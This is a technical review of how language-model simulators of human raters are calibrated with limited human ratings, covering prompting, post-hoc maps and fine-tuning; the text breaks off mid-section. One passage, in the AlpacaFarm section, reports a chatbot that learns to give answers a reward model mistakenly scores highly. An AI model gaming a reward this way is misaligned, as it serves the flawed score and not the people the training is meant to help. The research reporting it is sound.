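# Calibrating language-model simulators of human raters with limited human data

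## What is a simulator of human raters?

A simulator of human raters is a language model, along with any components added to it, that outputs the ratings people would give. Raters are people who label or score items such as comments, chatbot answers or survey questions. Because raters disagree, a simulator has to reproduce their disagreement as well as their typical answer. Researchers use simulators because collecting ratings from people is slow and expensive. Without adjustment, a language model usually gets the average rating, the spread of ratings, or both wrong, so its builders calibrate it by fitting it to whatever human ratings they have.

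In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) asked five American crowd workers whether the tweet "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" was offensive. Three said no and two said yes. The researchers collected five such ratings for each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. All five raters agreed on about 43% of the tweets, 29% split them four to one, and 28% split them three to two. Ordinary tweets are less contentious, because the researchers chose two-thirds of the sample from tweets on which a set of five automatic classifiers had disagreed.

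The raters seem to have disagreed despite being careful. The team excluded the work of anyone who scored below 70% on test tweets about which three linguists had agreed. When they read through the three-to-two cases, they found rhetorical questions, missing context and anger with no clear target, and they attributed the splits to real differences in interpretation. Those differences probably explain most of the disagreement, but not all of it. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on rater disagreement, cites a finding that raters answer inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. Some of the three-to-two splits would come out differently if the same five people rated the tweets again a week later.

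### Simulator and judge

Many developers use language models as judges to grade other texts automatically. A judge is meant to give the correct verdict. The majority verdict on the Fox News tweet is "not offensive", and a judge that outputs this with full confidence gets a perfect score. The same output is a poor simulation of the five raters because it leaves out the two who disagreed.

Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) point out in *Human-Residual Steering* that most work on aligning judges with people targets the mean or majority rating, and that a judge can agree well with those while missing how much people differ. They compared an unfitted judge, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5, with 14 sets of human ratings of summaries, dialogue, model answers and short texts, each with several raters per item. The average gap between the judge's distribution of ratings and the human one was 0.565,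 on a measure that runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for ones that don't overlap.

The majority verdict can also change when different people do the rating. Lyu and colleagues cite ChaosNLI, a project that had 100 raters label each sentence pair. In the subsets it selected from two older datasets, the new majority differed from the original label for 25% and 32% of the pairs. Similarly, if 40% of all potential raters find the tweet offensive, the majority of a new random panel of five will call it offensive about 32% of the time. A simulator that outputs 40% describes the population those panels come from, whereas a judge that says "not offensive" will contradict nearly a third of them.

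### Three targets

A simulator can try to predict three things. The first is the population mean, which is the average rating over all items and raters (for the tweets, the share of all ratings that are "offensive"). The second is an item's label distribution, which is the share of raters who give it each possible rating. The third is one person's rating of one item.

Success on one target does not bring success on the others. Put a second tweet from the same study, "You're a bumbling fool", beside the first. Four of its five raters called it offensive, so the two tweets together have six "offensive" ratings out of ten. Here is how three imaginary simulators would do:

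| Simulator's rule | Overall share "offensive" (true value 60%) | Error in the two label distributions | Average chance of matching a given rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% "offensive" for every tweet | 60% | 20 points on each | 52% |
| Random draws from each tweet's true split | 60% | none | 60% |
| The majority verdict for everyone | 50% | 40 points and 20 points | 70% |

The majority rule is effectively a judge. It matches individual raters most often but does worst on both the mean and the distributions. When nothing is known about a particular rater, the most common answer is always the best guess, whereas a random draw from the true distribution sometimes assigns the minority answer to a rater who didn't give it. Choosing a simulator by how often it matches individual ratings therefore tends to select against realistic disagreement. Predicting every rater perfectly would also give the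 correct distribution and mean for those raters, but no simulator gets near that.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition built around this difference. Entrants could predict each item's label distribution, the label a specific rater gave, or both, on the same data. In one exchange from its sarcasm dataset (about 7,000 items, 872 raters), Steve says "hi!" and the reply is "hi". Four people rated the reply's sarcasm on a six-point scale and gave it 1, 3, 1 and 2. The correct answer to the distribution task puts half the weight on 1 and a quarter each on 2 and 3, while the individual task requires predicting which rating each person gave. Two of the teams predicted the raters one by one, then pooled the predictions into a distribution. Individual ratings can't be recovered from a distribution in the same way, because it doesn't record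 who gave which answer.

### Marginal, structural and individual fidelity

Survey researchers divide up the problem a little differently. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, worked with 1,466 people in South Korea who in May 2020 had rated the accuracy of 36 claims about Covid-19, half of them false. The team set aside 74 of these people (5%) as a pilot sample, the small set of real ratings available for calibration, and compared simulated with real answers for the other 1,392. They distinguish three kinds of fidelity:

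- Marginal fidelity means that the overall distribution of simulated ratings matches the human one.
- Structural fidelity means that the relations between variables match. If faith in one's own intuition goes with believing false claims among real people, it should do so to the same degree among simulated ones.
- Individual fidelity means that each simulated person's answers track those of the real person behind the description.

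Structural fidelity has no equivalent among the three targets above, and the tweet example illustrates why it is needed. If the two people who took offense were both regular Fox viewers, a simulator that gave the two "offensive" votes to non-viewers would have the right split but would mislead anyone studying how viewing habits affect offense.

In the Korean data, methods ranked differently on marginal and structural fidelity. One method described each person in the prompt, added the answers of five pilot respondents as examples, and asked for all 36 ratings at once. It ranked second of six methods on marginal fidelity but last on structural fidelity, as measured by correlations. Another method gave a description without examples and asked about one claim at a time. It ranked second on structural fidelity and fourth on marginal fidelity. These ranks come from a single survey and a single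 draw of 74 people, so the exact order is weak evidence. A fine-tuned model ranked first on both, which suggests that improving one doesn't have to worsen the other.

Structure may be the hardest of the three to get right. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites work on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, in which neither fine-tuning nor persona prompting reproduced the correlations between people's answers. (Persona prompting means describing a person in the prompt and asking the model to answer as that person.)

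### What simulators are used for

Simulators of human raters are mostly used in research that would otherwise need human subjects. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) lists several such uses: reproducing survey results, rerunning classic experiments, filling artificial societies with agents, and testing recommender systems. Dataset builders also use simulated raters to spend less on labeling, and AI developers use them in place of the people who compare a model's answers during training.

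Each use of a simulator requires a different kind of fidelity. A pollster who wants one percentage can tolerate poor individual predictions, but a sociologist running a regression needs the simulated data to preserve the relationships between variables. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that fidelity has to be established for the particular procedure and application, because a model's general ability is not enough to establish it. *SimBench* (2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of group-level human behavior and found limited skill even in the best of them. Larger models did better, but the standard training that makes a chatbot helpful and agreeable made models worse at simulating diverse opinions, which makes sense if that training rewards one preferred answer. Models have improved since October 2025, so the scores may be out of date, but the conflict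 between training for helpfulness and simulating diverse opinions is less likely to go away by itself.

#### AlpacaFarm

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to deliberately simulate disagreement between raters. Chatbots learn in part from human choices between two answers to the same request. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the chatbot further to produce high-scoring answers. AlpacaFarm replaced the human raters with language models so researchers could test training methods cheaply.

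The human benchmark consisted of 16 crowd workers (13 according to the paper's limitations section), picked from 34 because they agreed with the authors more than 70% of the time. The team imitated a pool of such workers with 13 simulated raters that used different models, prompt formats and examples. For training runs, they also flipped 25% of the simulated choices at random.

The 13-rater pool comes closer to the variability of human ratings than a single GPT-4 prompt does, but it doesn't agree with humans more often. The pool matched the majority of three humans 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%), while a single GPT-4 prompt matched it 68% of the time. Dubois and colleagues measured variability as how often one rating departs from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.26 for the pool without the random flips, 0.43 for the pool with them,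 and only 0.1 for a single GPT-4 prompt.

That gap changed the conclusions of experiments. With human choices, a chatbot trained to raise the reward model's scores improved at first, then got worse as it learned to give answers that the reward model mistakenly scored highly. The noisy pool reproduced this decline. The single GPT-4 prompt did not, and a researcher relying on it would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer.

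The noisy pool was the better test bed, but the single GPT-4 prompt was better for training a chatbot that people would use. Human evaluators preferred the chatbot trained on the noisy pool to a fixed reference model 43% of the time, against 50% for the one trained on the single prompt. The starting model had scored 44%, so training with the more faithful simulator produced no improvement.

AlpacaFarm's noise was crude, though, because a fixed flip rate adds the same amount of dissent to every item, whether people are split on it or unanimous. It can match the average level of human disagreement without any information about which items people disagree on.

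#### Choices from a reward model

A reward model can supply disagreement that varies from item to item. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study of how to train chatbots with fewer human choices, built a simulator from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper's account of the simulator describes its training data only as real human feedback. Given a request and two answers, the model computes rewards R₁ and R₂, and the probability that a simulated rater picks the first answer is

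P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The program then draws a choice at random with that probability. P depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 give P ≈ 0.60, the same three-to-two division as the Fox News tweet, and equal rewards give P = 0.5. Doubling both rewards leaves the preferred answer unchanged but moves P to 0.69. So a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still simulate too much or too little disagreement, because the scale of its rewards is wrong.

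The simulator replaced people for 200,000 training requests and also scored the finished chatbots. Asghari and colleagues argue that a simulator much larger than the chatbots under study behaves in complex enough ways for the results to carry over to humans. That may be so, but they measured the more than tenfold reduction in the number of choices needed using simulated choices. The formula also doesn't represent differences between individual raters, because it draws every choice from the same average person with a random element.

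### The right label with the wrong spread

*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) reports that in content moderation, language models that haven't been fitted to human ratings lean toward calling texts offensive, and their label distributions do not match those of people. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined this mismatch more closely in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, using 2,000 English Reddit comments. Three to five raters had labeled each comment with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". The researchers ran each of four unfitted models 40 times on every comment and treated the spread of its answers as that model's distribution.

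The unfitted models' average divergence from the human distributions was between 0.45 and 0.59, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on ratings from the same collection, got 0.30. The unfitted models were also poor at predicting which comments people would disagree about. Their uncertainty had a correlation of only 0.20 to 0.24 with human uncertainty, compared with 0.47 for the fine-tuned model.

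The models recognized some emotions much better than others. For "gratitude", which usually comes with a word like "thanks", their rates of choosing the label correlated with the human rates at 0.63 to 0.76. For "realization", which a reader has to infer, the correlation was 0.06 to 0.18. So the title's claim that models capture the labels holds for emotions with obvious verbal markers but is too strong for the rest. Even on comments where all the raters agreed, the unfitted models' divergence was 0.31 to 0.56, so they failed on the common label as well as the spread. Part of the remaining gap comes from the human data, since three to five people give only a rough estimate of a distribution over 28 categories.

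### Where human ratings can enter

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of using real answers from two US surveys. In one, about 8,500 people reported what they ate. In the other, groups of 691 and 643 people each answered one opinion question. The methods use these answers to change the prompt, the model's weights or the final estimate. Calibrating the model's output can be grouped with changing the prompt, because both leave the model itself unchanged.

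For the tweets, a developer could put a few rated examples into the prompt, or fit a post-hoc map, a small function that converts the model's raw output (say, 10% "offensive") into a prediction of the human ratings (40%). The developer could also fine-tune the model, using the ratings to change its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Another option is rectification, which leaves the simulator unchanged and corrects a population estimate by the simulator's average error on items or people with real ratings. Rectification can correct the overall share of "offensive" ratings, but it doesn't correct the individual simulated ratings. These methods all use the same scarce human ratings, so if the developer spends all of them on fine-tuning, none remain to measure the error that rectification needs.

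## How can a few ratings be used without retraining?

Fine-tuning requires computing power, access to the model's weights and usually many ratings. A developer who has only a few dozen ratings, or who can reach the model only through a company's interface, can instead put the ratings into the prompt or fit a post-hoc map to the model's output.

Here, "without retraining" means that researchers did not update the model's weights after the new ratings arrived. In several of the studies below, they had already trained the model on other people's ratings or on majority labels.

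### Past ratings in the prompt

A developer could predict how one person will judge the Fox News tweet by showing the model ten tweets that person has already rated, with the ratings, and asking it for the next rating. When the goal is to predict a whole group's ratings, the examples can show more or less of the group's disagreement. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) distinguishes examples that show only the majority label, list every rater's label, or give the labels as probabilities.

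In the Korean Covid-19 survey, the examples came from five other respondents, and this method reproduced the relations between answers worse than any other method compared. A rater's own ratings should reveal more about her. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes an entry to the 2025 competition on rater disagreement. The entry predicted each rater's ratings separately, with that rater's available ratings in the prompt. Its developers found these examples crucial to performance. They had also trained the model further beforehand, partly to make it better at learning from such examples, and this training significantly improved performance on one dataset.

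### Value profiles

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared four things that a prompt might contain about a rater:

- Nothing, in which case the model can only predict how raters in general respond to the item.
- Demographics, such as country, religiosity or political affiliation.
- Examples, meaning up to n of the rater's own past ratings.
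- A value profile, which is a short description of what the rater seems to care about. A second language model writes it after reading the same past ratings. One such description includes the phrase "High tolerance for offensive language".

They used six datasets. The last column gives the average number of ratings per rater.

| Dataset | What the raters judged | Raters | Ratings | Per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
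| OpinionQA | US opinion survey questions | 10,000 | 731,000 | 73 |
| ValuePrism | Whether actions are moral | 4,500 | 199,000 | 44 |
| DICES | Toxicity in chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | 406 |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Hate speech in comments | 864 | 37,000 | 43 |
| Prism | Which chatbot answer is better | 1,400 | 8,000 | 6 |
| Habermas-Likert | UK opinion statements | 259 | 3,100 | 12 |

The team treated each value, right or duty in the ValuePrism collection as a separate rater, so the ValuePrism results are weak evidence about how people disagree.

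The researchers trained a separate copy of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, for each kind of description. They trained each copy on half of the raters and tested it on the other half, so the test raters' own ratings reached the model only through the prompt. For each rater, the researchers used a random portion of the ratings (about half on average) as examples or as material for the profile, and the model predicted the rest.

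Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each kind of description improved the predicted probabilities. Suppose that, with no information about a person, the model gives a 50% probability to the rating she chose, and that this rises to 60% when the model is given her past ratings. The prediction loss, which is −log₂ of that probability, falls by 0.26 bits, from 1 to 0.74. The average reduction over all the test ratings is the usable information in that kind of description.

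Examples helped most, improving predictions significantly on all four large datasets and less clearly on the two small ones. Profiles were the next most helpful. Those written by Gemini 1.5 Pro preserved more than 70% of the usable information in the examples on each large dataset, and those written by smaller models helped on every large dataset except DICES. Demographics usually added little, except on OpinionQA, where political affiliation predicts answers to political questions well and demographics were at least as informative as profiles. Combining a profile with demographics generally worked best of all.

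The study provides less evidence about how many examples a developer needs. Gains were weaker on the two datasets with the fewest ratings per person (6 and 12), which is consistent with a handful of examples being too few. But those datasets were also too small to train the model well or to measure its gains precisely, so this evidence is inconclusive. The large human datasets averaged around 20 to 200 past ratings per rater. Sorensen and colleagues list the sensitivity of profiles to the number of ratings as a topic for future work.

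A profile discards some information, but a person can read it and correct it. One test item asked whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. With a profile that stressed individual liberty, the model put 92% on "moral", and with one that put the collective good first, it put 94% on "immoral". The team picked pairs of profiles with very different predictions, so a typical pair would differ less. Gemini correctly matched profiles to predictions in such pairs 80% to 96% of the time, which suggests that the predictions follow the ordinary meaning of the profile text.

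Profiles also make it possible to sort people into a few types. The researchers chose a small set of profiles that together best predicted the training raters' ratings, then assigned each new rater the profile that best fit her ratings. Two types kept 60% of the usable information on DICES and 51% on OpinionQA. On both datasets, eight types did about as well as writing an individual profile for everyone, and choosing among eight profiles should take fewer ratings than writing a new one. Hate speech and ValuePrism raters didn't fit into a few types as well.

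The results were weaker for simulating a whole group. The team drew 100 profiles for each item and calculated how often raters with those profiles would agree. These estimates explained less than 20% of the variation in how often real raters agreed, though that agreement was measured only roughly because each item had about five raters.

### A small worked example of a map

A post-hoc map translates between two scales. Suppose a model scores five chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and a person has rated the same five. The model's scores average 4.2 and run from 3.6 to 4.8, while the human ratings average 3 and use the whole scale. Here are three maps fitted to these ratings:

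| Answer | Human rating | Model's score | Linear map | Isotonic map | Quantile map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 4 |
| E | 4 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Average error | | 1.4 | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The linear map is the straight line that minimizes the squared error: 3 + 2.67 × (score − 4.2). It lowers the model's scores on average and spreads them further apart. If the model gives a sixth answer 4.35, the predicted human rating is 3.4.

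The isotonic map can take any shape that never gives a higher score a lower prediction, and it is chosen to minimize squared error. The person rated B below A although the model scored B higher, so the map gives both their average rating, 1.5. It averages the ratings of D and E for the same reason.

The quantile map matches the model's scores to human ratings by rank, so the lowest score becomes the lowest rating, the next lowest score becomes the next lowest rating, and so on. A score j becomes F_H⁻¹(F_J(j)), where F_J(j) is the share of the model's scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human rating at the same point in the human distribution.

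The isotonic map has the smallest error on these five answers, but it never predicts a 1 or a 5. The quantile map makes twice the error and reproduces the human distribution exactly. A researcher who wants good guesses about single items would choose differently from one who wants a realistic population of ratings. (Five ratings would be far too few in practice, and the isotonic map's 0.4 is flattering because the same ratings served to fit the map and to test it.)

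### How many ratings a map needs

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 such methods on five existing collections of human scores for summaries, chatbot answers and replies in longer conversations, all on five-point scales. Four language models, including GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K3, scored the same texts. For each combination of model and rating task, the researchers fitted the maps to 70% of the data and tested them on the rest.

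The table gives median results. The row for unadjusted scores is derived from the percentage improvements in the paper. The distance between distributions is how many scale points ratings would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

| Map | Average error per item | Distance between distributions | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
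| Isotonic | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Quantile | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

The linear and isotonic maps each reduced the error on single items by over a quarter, but the linear map didn't improve the shape of the distribution and the isotonic map made it slightly worse. Both maps squeezed the ratings toward the middle, as in the five-answer example. The quantile map improved both the single-item error and the shape. Unlike in the example, it was also slightly more accurate than the isotonic map on single items, because here the maps were tested on ratings that weren't used to fit them. Subasic and colleagues proposed quantile matching for this purpose themselves, so its first place overall would be stronger evidence if another team replicated it.

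The study found no sample size at which the best method switched from a simple map to a flexible one. The quantile map, which the researchers updated after every new rating, had a lower average error over the whole run than the methods they fitted once, even when those methods had all the data. Going from 10% to 100% of the available ratings reduced the error of the methods fitted once by only 4.3%.

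A developer could stop at 100 or 200 ratings. Across the methods that learn as ratings arrive, stopping at 100 typically left the error about 9% above the lowest error in the same run, and stopping at 200 typically left it 5% to 6% above. Five automatic rules for detecting when the fit had stopped improving all did worse than these fixed limits.

In some of the study's headline results, quantile matching reached the target error with far fewer ratings: about 1% of the summary ratings and 9% of the conversation ratings, or roughly 10 and 75 by the paper's counts. But the target appears to be a single error level averaged over all five collections, which an easy collection can meet almost immediately. With ten ratings, each one shifts the estimated human distribution by ten percentage points, so a map fitted to them can't be reliable about rare ratings.

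None of the methods reached the target on BiGGen Bench with any amount of data. BiGGen Bench uses a different scoring guide for each item, so a 4 on one item may not mean the same as a 4 on another, and a single map averages over all the guides. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate map for each rated quality.

### Wrong order, right scale

In the five-answer example, the model scored B above A and E above D, but the person ranked both pairs the other way. The linear and quantile maps keep the model's order, and the isotonic map turns the mistakes into ties. Any monotone map, meaning one that never gives a lower prediction to a higher score, can correct scores that are too high or too close together, but it can't recover the correct order of items that the model ranked wrongly.

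In Subasic and colleagues' comparison, the median rank correlation between model and human scores was 0.494 both before and after calibration. A developer who uses the scores to pick the better of two answers would therefore gain nothing from a monotone map. Calibration did close 84% of the gap in error between the small open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, so most of the small model's extra error probably came from how it used the rating scale.

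A quantile map is risky because it does not use information about which human rating belongs to which item. Even if a model's scores were random, the map would make them match the human distribution exactly. With the same random scores, an isotonic map fitted to enough data would be nearly flat and predict close to the average rating for every item, which would make the failure visible. Anyone who uses a quantile map should separately check how well the scores correlate with human ratings.

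### Mapping a whole distribution

The maps described so far convert one score into another. A simulator of disagreement has to output the share of raters who choose each label, such as 60% "mild" and 40% "moderate", which requires a different kind of map.

Suppose three of five raters call an insulting comment mild and two call it moderate, while a model gives 90% to mild, 8% to moderate and 2% to severe. The Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and actual shares, is 0.19. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides the logarithms of the model's probabilities by one number, the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 2 gives 69%, 21% and 10%, and lowers the Brier score to 0.06. If the model also generally gives "moderate" too little probability, a further correction can double that category's probability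 on every comment and rescale again. This gives 57%, 34% and 9%, and lowers the score to 0.01.

A Dirichlet map makes both kinds of correction at once. It computes

q = softmax(W log p + b),

where p holds the model's probabilities, q holds the corrected ones, and softmax turns any list of numbers into positive shares that sum to 1. With three categories, W is a grid of nine numbers and b is a list of three, so the map has 12 parameters. Temperature scaling is the special case in which W has the same number all along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and b is zero.

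Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, tested these maps on 9,553 Instagram comments. Five crowd workers had rated how severe each comment was as cyberbullying, and all five chose the same level for only 4.1% of them. The model was DeBERTa, a small language model that the team had fine-tuned on the majority labels. This setup is quite different from a prompted chatbot with a few dozen ratings, because the model had already learned from thousands of human labels. The team wanted to know whether it needed a second round of training to predict disagreement.

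| Step | Brier score | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on majority labels | 0.294 | 0% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 | 50% |
| Dirichlet map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Dirichlet map, fitted to label distributions | 0.144 | 67% |
| Training on label distributions, then the map | 0.137 | 70% |

The last column measures progress toward the noise floor of 0.069, the score a perfect model would get against samples of five raters. The map closed two-thirds of the gap to that floor, mostly by reducing the model's overconfidence, which required no information about how the raters had split. Retraining added only three points. A map with about a thousand parameters scored 0.143, hardly better than the 12-parameter map.

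The map doesn't need several ratings per comment either. When Bisharat and colleagues fitted it to one rating per comment, it scored 0.146, the same as when they used all five. Its 12 parameters describe the model's tendencies across the whole collection, and these can be estimated just as well from one rating on each of many comments. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore collect one rating on each of many items to fit the map, and repeated ratings on a smaller set to test it. These fits used thousands of comments, so they don't show how well the map would work with only 100.

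The Dirichlet map's advantage may not hold on other tasks. On a collection of ironic texts, both it and temperature scaling recovered 63% of the possible improvement. On a five-level collection of abuse toward chatbots, the map recovered 22% and temperature scaling 27%. With five categories the map has 30 parameters, so overfitting may explain why it did worse. Temperature scaling helped on all three collections and is the safer starting point for a small sample.

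The ordering problem also affects distributions. The correlation between the model's confidence and the raters' disagreement was only 0.117, and after calibration the related measure of model uncertainty was still only 0.143. The model's uncertainty was barely better than chance at identifying contested comments. Much like AlpacaFarm's random flips, the calibration map made the predictions less extreme overall without showing which comments divide people. It also doesn't show who disagrees. On the irony texts, calibration improved the fit to both men's and women's ratings, but the fit for women remained worse by about the same amount.

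### More questions, and a map for each rater

A map can reorder items if it takes more than one number per item as input. In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) asked a language model nine questions about each text and fitted a map that combines the answers into a prediction for each rater.

Their texts were conversations between a user and a technical-support chatbot. The researchers generated 250 conversations with simulated users, and three of 24 professional annotators rated each one. A quality check left 741 completed questionnaires, about 31 per rater. Each questionnaire covered eight specific qualities, such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, plus overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. For the main test, 13 of the same raters held 223 real conversations with the chatbots and rated them.

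The method works in four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers each of the nine questions separately. The researchers record the probability it gives to every possible answer, which yields about 35 numbers per conversation.
2. These numbers go into a small neural network with two hidden layers. Each layer multiplies its input by W + Wᵃ, where W is a set of weights common to all raters and Wᵃ is an adjustment for rater a.
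3. The output layer, which also has common and rater-specific weights, gives the probability that rater a would choose each possible answer to a question.
4. The predicted rating is the average of the answers, weighted by their probabilities. If the network gives 10%, 20%, 50% and 20% to ratings 1 to 4, the prediction is 2.8.

GPT-3.5 never changes. The researchers trained only the small network, first to predict the raters' answers to all nine questions and then to predict overall satisfaction alone. The other eight questions give the network more to learn from than the 741 satisfaction ratings alone would. Because some weights are shared, the network learns from all the raters and needs each rater's 31 questionnaires only to learn how that rater differs from the rest.

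The next table shows each method's root-mean-square error in predicting overall satisfaction in the real conversations. This measure gives extra weight to large misses.

| Method | Error | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's most probable rating | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5's average rating | 0.901 | 0.143 |
| The same constant for every conversation | 0.82 | |
| Calibrated on the satisfaction question alone | 0.784 | 0.211 |
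| Calibrated on all nine questions | 0.422 | 0.350 |

Without calibration, GPT-3.5 did worse than a constant guess of the average rating. Calibrating its answer to the satisfaction question barely beat that guess, even with separate weights for each rater, because the answer contained little information about what people thought. Most of the improvement came from the other eight questions.

The size of the improvement is less certain because the correlation and error columns are inconsistent. Predictions that correlate with the ratings at 0.35 can account for only about 12% of the variance, which would leave an error of roughly 0.77. An error of 0.422 would mean that they account for about 73%. Unless Hashemi and colleagues calculated the two figures on different bases, one of them is wrong. Both columns rank the methods in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the size of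 the improvement.

Removing the rater-specific weights raised the error from 0.422 to 0.601, more than any other change to the network or the questions. In another experiment, the researchers gave the network the rater's own answers to the eight specific questions as well as GPT-3.5's, and the error fell to 0.289. Removing the rater-specific weights from this version raised the error to 0.389, but adding a simple isotonic map for each rater lowered it to 0.302. So these raters seem to have weighed the eight qualities similarly and differed mainly in how they used the four-point scale. A developer with too few ratings to fit a network might get much of the rater-specific correction from one small map per rater, provided the model answers the specific questions well.

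To see how much human data the network needs, Hashemi and colleagues trained it on random portions of the 741 questionnaires, repeating each size 50 times. Performance was reasonable with 20% of them (about 148 questionnaires, or six per rater) and nearly flat from 80% (about 593, or 25 per rater). Results varied less between random portions as the portions grew, so with only six questionnaires per rater, performance depends more on which ones are collected. Each questionnaire has nine questions, so even 20% of them contain about 1,300 human answers. These results apply only to raters included in the fitting, since the network has no weights specific to a new rater.

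## How is a simulator trained on ratings?

LLM-RUBRIC trained a small network on the ratings and left GPT-3.5 unchanged. Fine-tuning instead changes the language model's weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the ratings people gave.

### The training examples

Each training example pairs an input with the rating the model should predict. The input contains the item and usually some information about the rater. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the rater is a 29-year-old woman who has never married, has some college education and is somewhat liberal. The item is a short story about a high-school graduate whose parents work in a factory, followed by a question about how likely the rater would be to recommend history, on a scale of 1 to 6. The model should predict the number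 she chose.

Developers identify the rater in different ways:

- Kolluri and colleagues describe each person's demographics in words. Choi and colleagues, working with the Korean Covid-19 survey, add the person's answers to questions about thinking style, news habits and feelings about the pandemic.
- Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, put everyone with the same answers to five or six background questions into one group. The target is the share of the group that chose each option.
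- Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, train a separate version of the model for each rater, so the input needs only the item.

A developer with more data than the budget allows has to leave some out. The procedure in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) drops whole respondents and keeps every answer from the rest, which preserves the range of questions.

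As in the comparison of value profiles, the loss for each example is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the actual rating. For example, two of five raters called the Fox News tweet offensive. If the model gives "offensive" a probability of 10%, the average loss over the five ratings is 1.42 bits. The average is lowest, at 0.97 bits, when the model gives it 40%, the share of raters who chose it. Training on individual ratings can therefore teach a model how raters split, without anyone calculating the shares first.

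Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turned this into a general result about disagreement, which they measure by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. For humans who split 60/40, the chance is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and for a model that answers 90/10, it is 0.82. They prove that the gap between the human and model chances can't exceed the square root of the model's excess loss, measured with natural logarithms. The model's disagreement therefore has to approach the human level as the excess loss approaches zero. Here the excess is 1.42 − 0.97 = 0.45 bits, or 0.31 in natural units, so the gap can be at most 0.56, and it is actually 0.30.

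But the theorem concerns the loss on the whole population. A model can memorize the answers of a small pilot sample, reach a very low loss on those people, and still be wrong about everyone else. With limited data, a fine-tuned model can show either too little disagreement or too much. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, for three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two human answers. With enough training data, the ratio came close to 1 for all four.

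### Text or a classification head

A language model normally writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the Korean survey, the possible answers were four phrases ranging from "Not accurate at all" to "Very accurate", plus "Have not seen it". A model that writes out these phrases gives one answer per run, so the developer has to run it many times to see how its answers are distributed.

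The distribution of a simulator's answers also depends on the sampling settings. Kolluri and colleagues and *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* both sampled from their fine-tuned models at a temperature of 0.6. At that temperature, a model that has learned a 60/40 split perfectly will produce answers split 66/34, which understates the minority's share.

A classification head is a small network that takes the model's final internal state and produces one number for each permitted answer. Softmax turns these numbers into probabilities, so one run gives the whole distribution. The training loss depends only on the choice between permitted answers. If the model is instead trained to write its answer as text, the loss also covers words that are almost determined by the earlier ones, such as "all" after "Not accurate at".

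Huang and colleagues get a distribution without adding a head. They number the options, take the probability the model gives each number as its next token, and rescale these probabilities to sum to 1.

### A pilot sample of 74 people

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps a model's original weights fixed and adds a correction to some of its weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two much smaller matrices, and training changes only these smaller matrices. A rank-32 correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix therefore has about 262,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

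Choi and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on the Korean survey's 5% pilot sample, which contained 2,664 responses from 74 people. One version of the model wrote its answers as text, and the other had a classification head.

The researchers gave each respondent a discernment score, which is the average accuracy rating for true claims minus the average for false ones. The table compares simulated and real scores for the other 1,392 people. Structural agreement measures how closely discernment's correlations with 12 characteristics, such as age and faith in intuition, match between the simulated and real data. It equals 1 only if all 12 correlations match in direction and size. The distribution distance is in scale points, as it was for the post-hoc maps.

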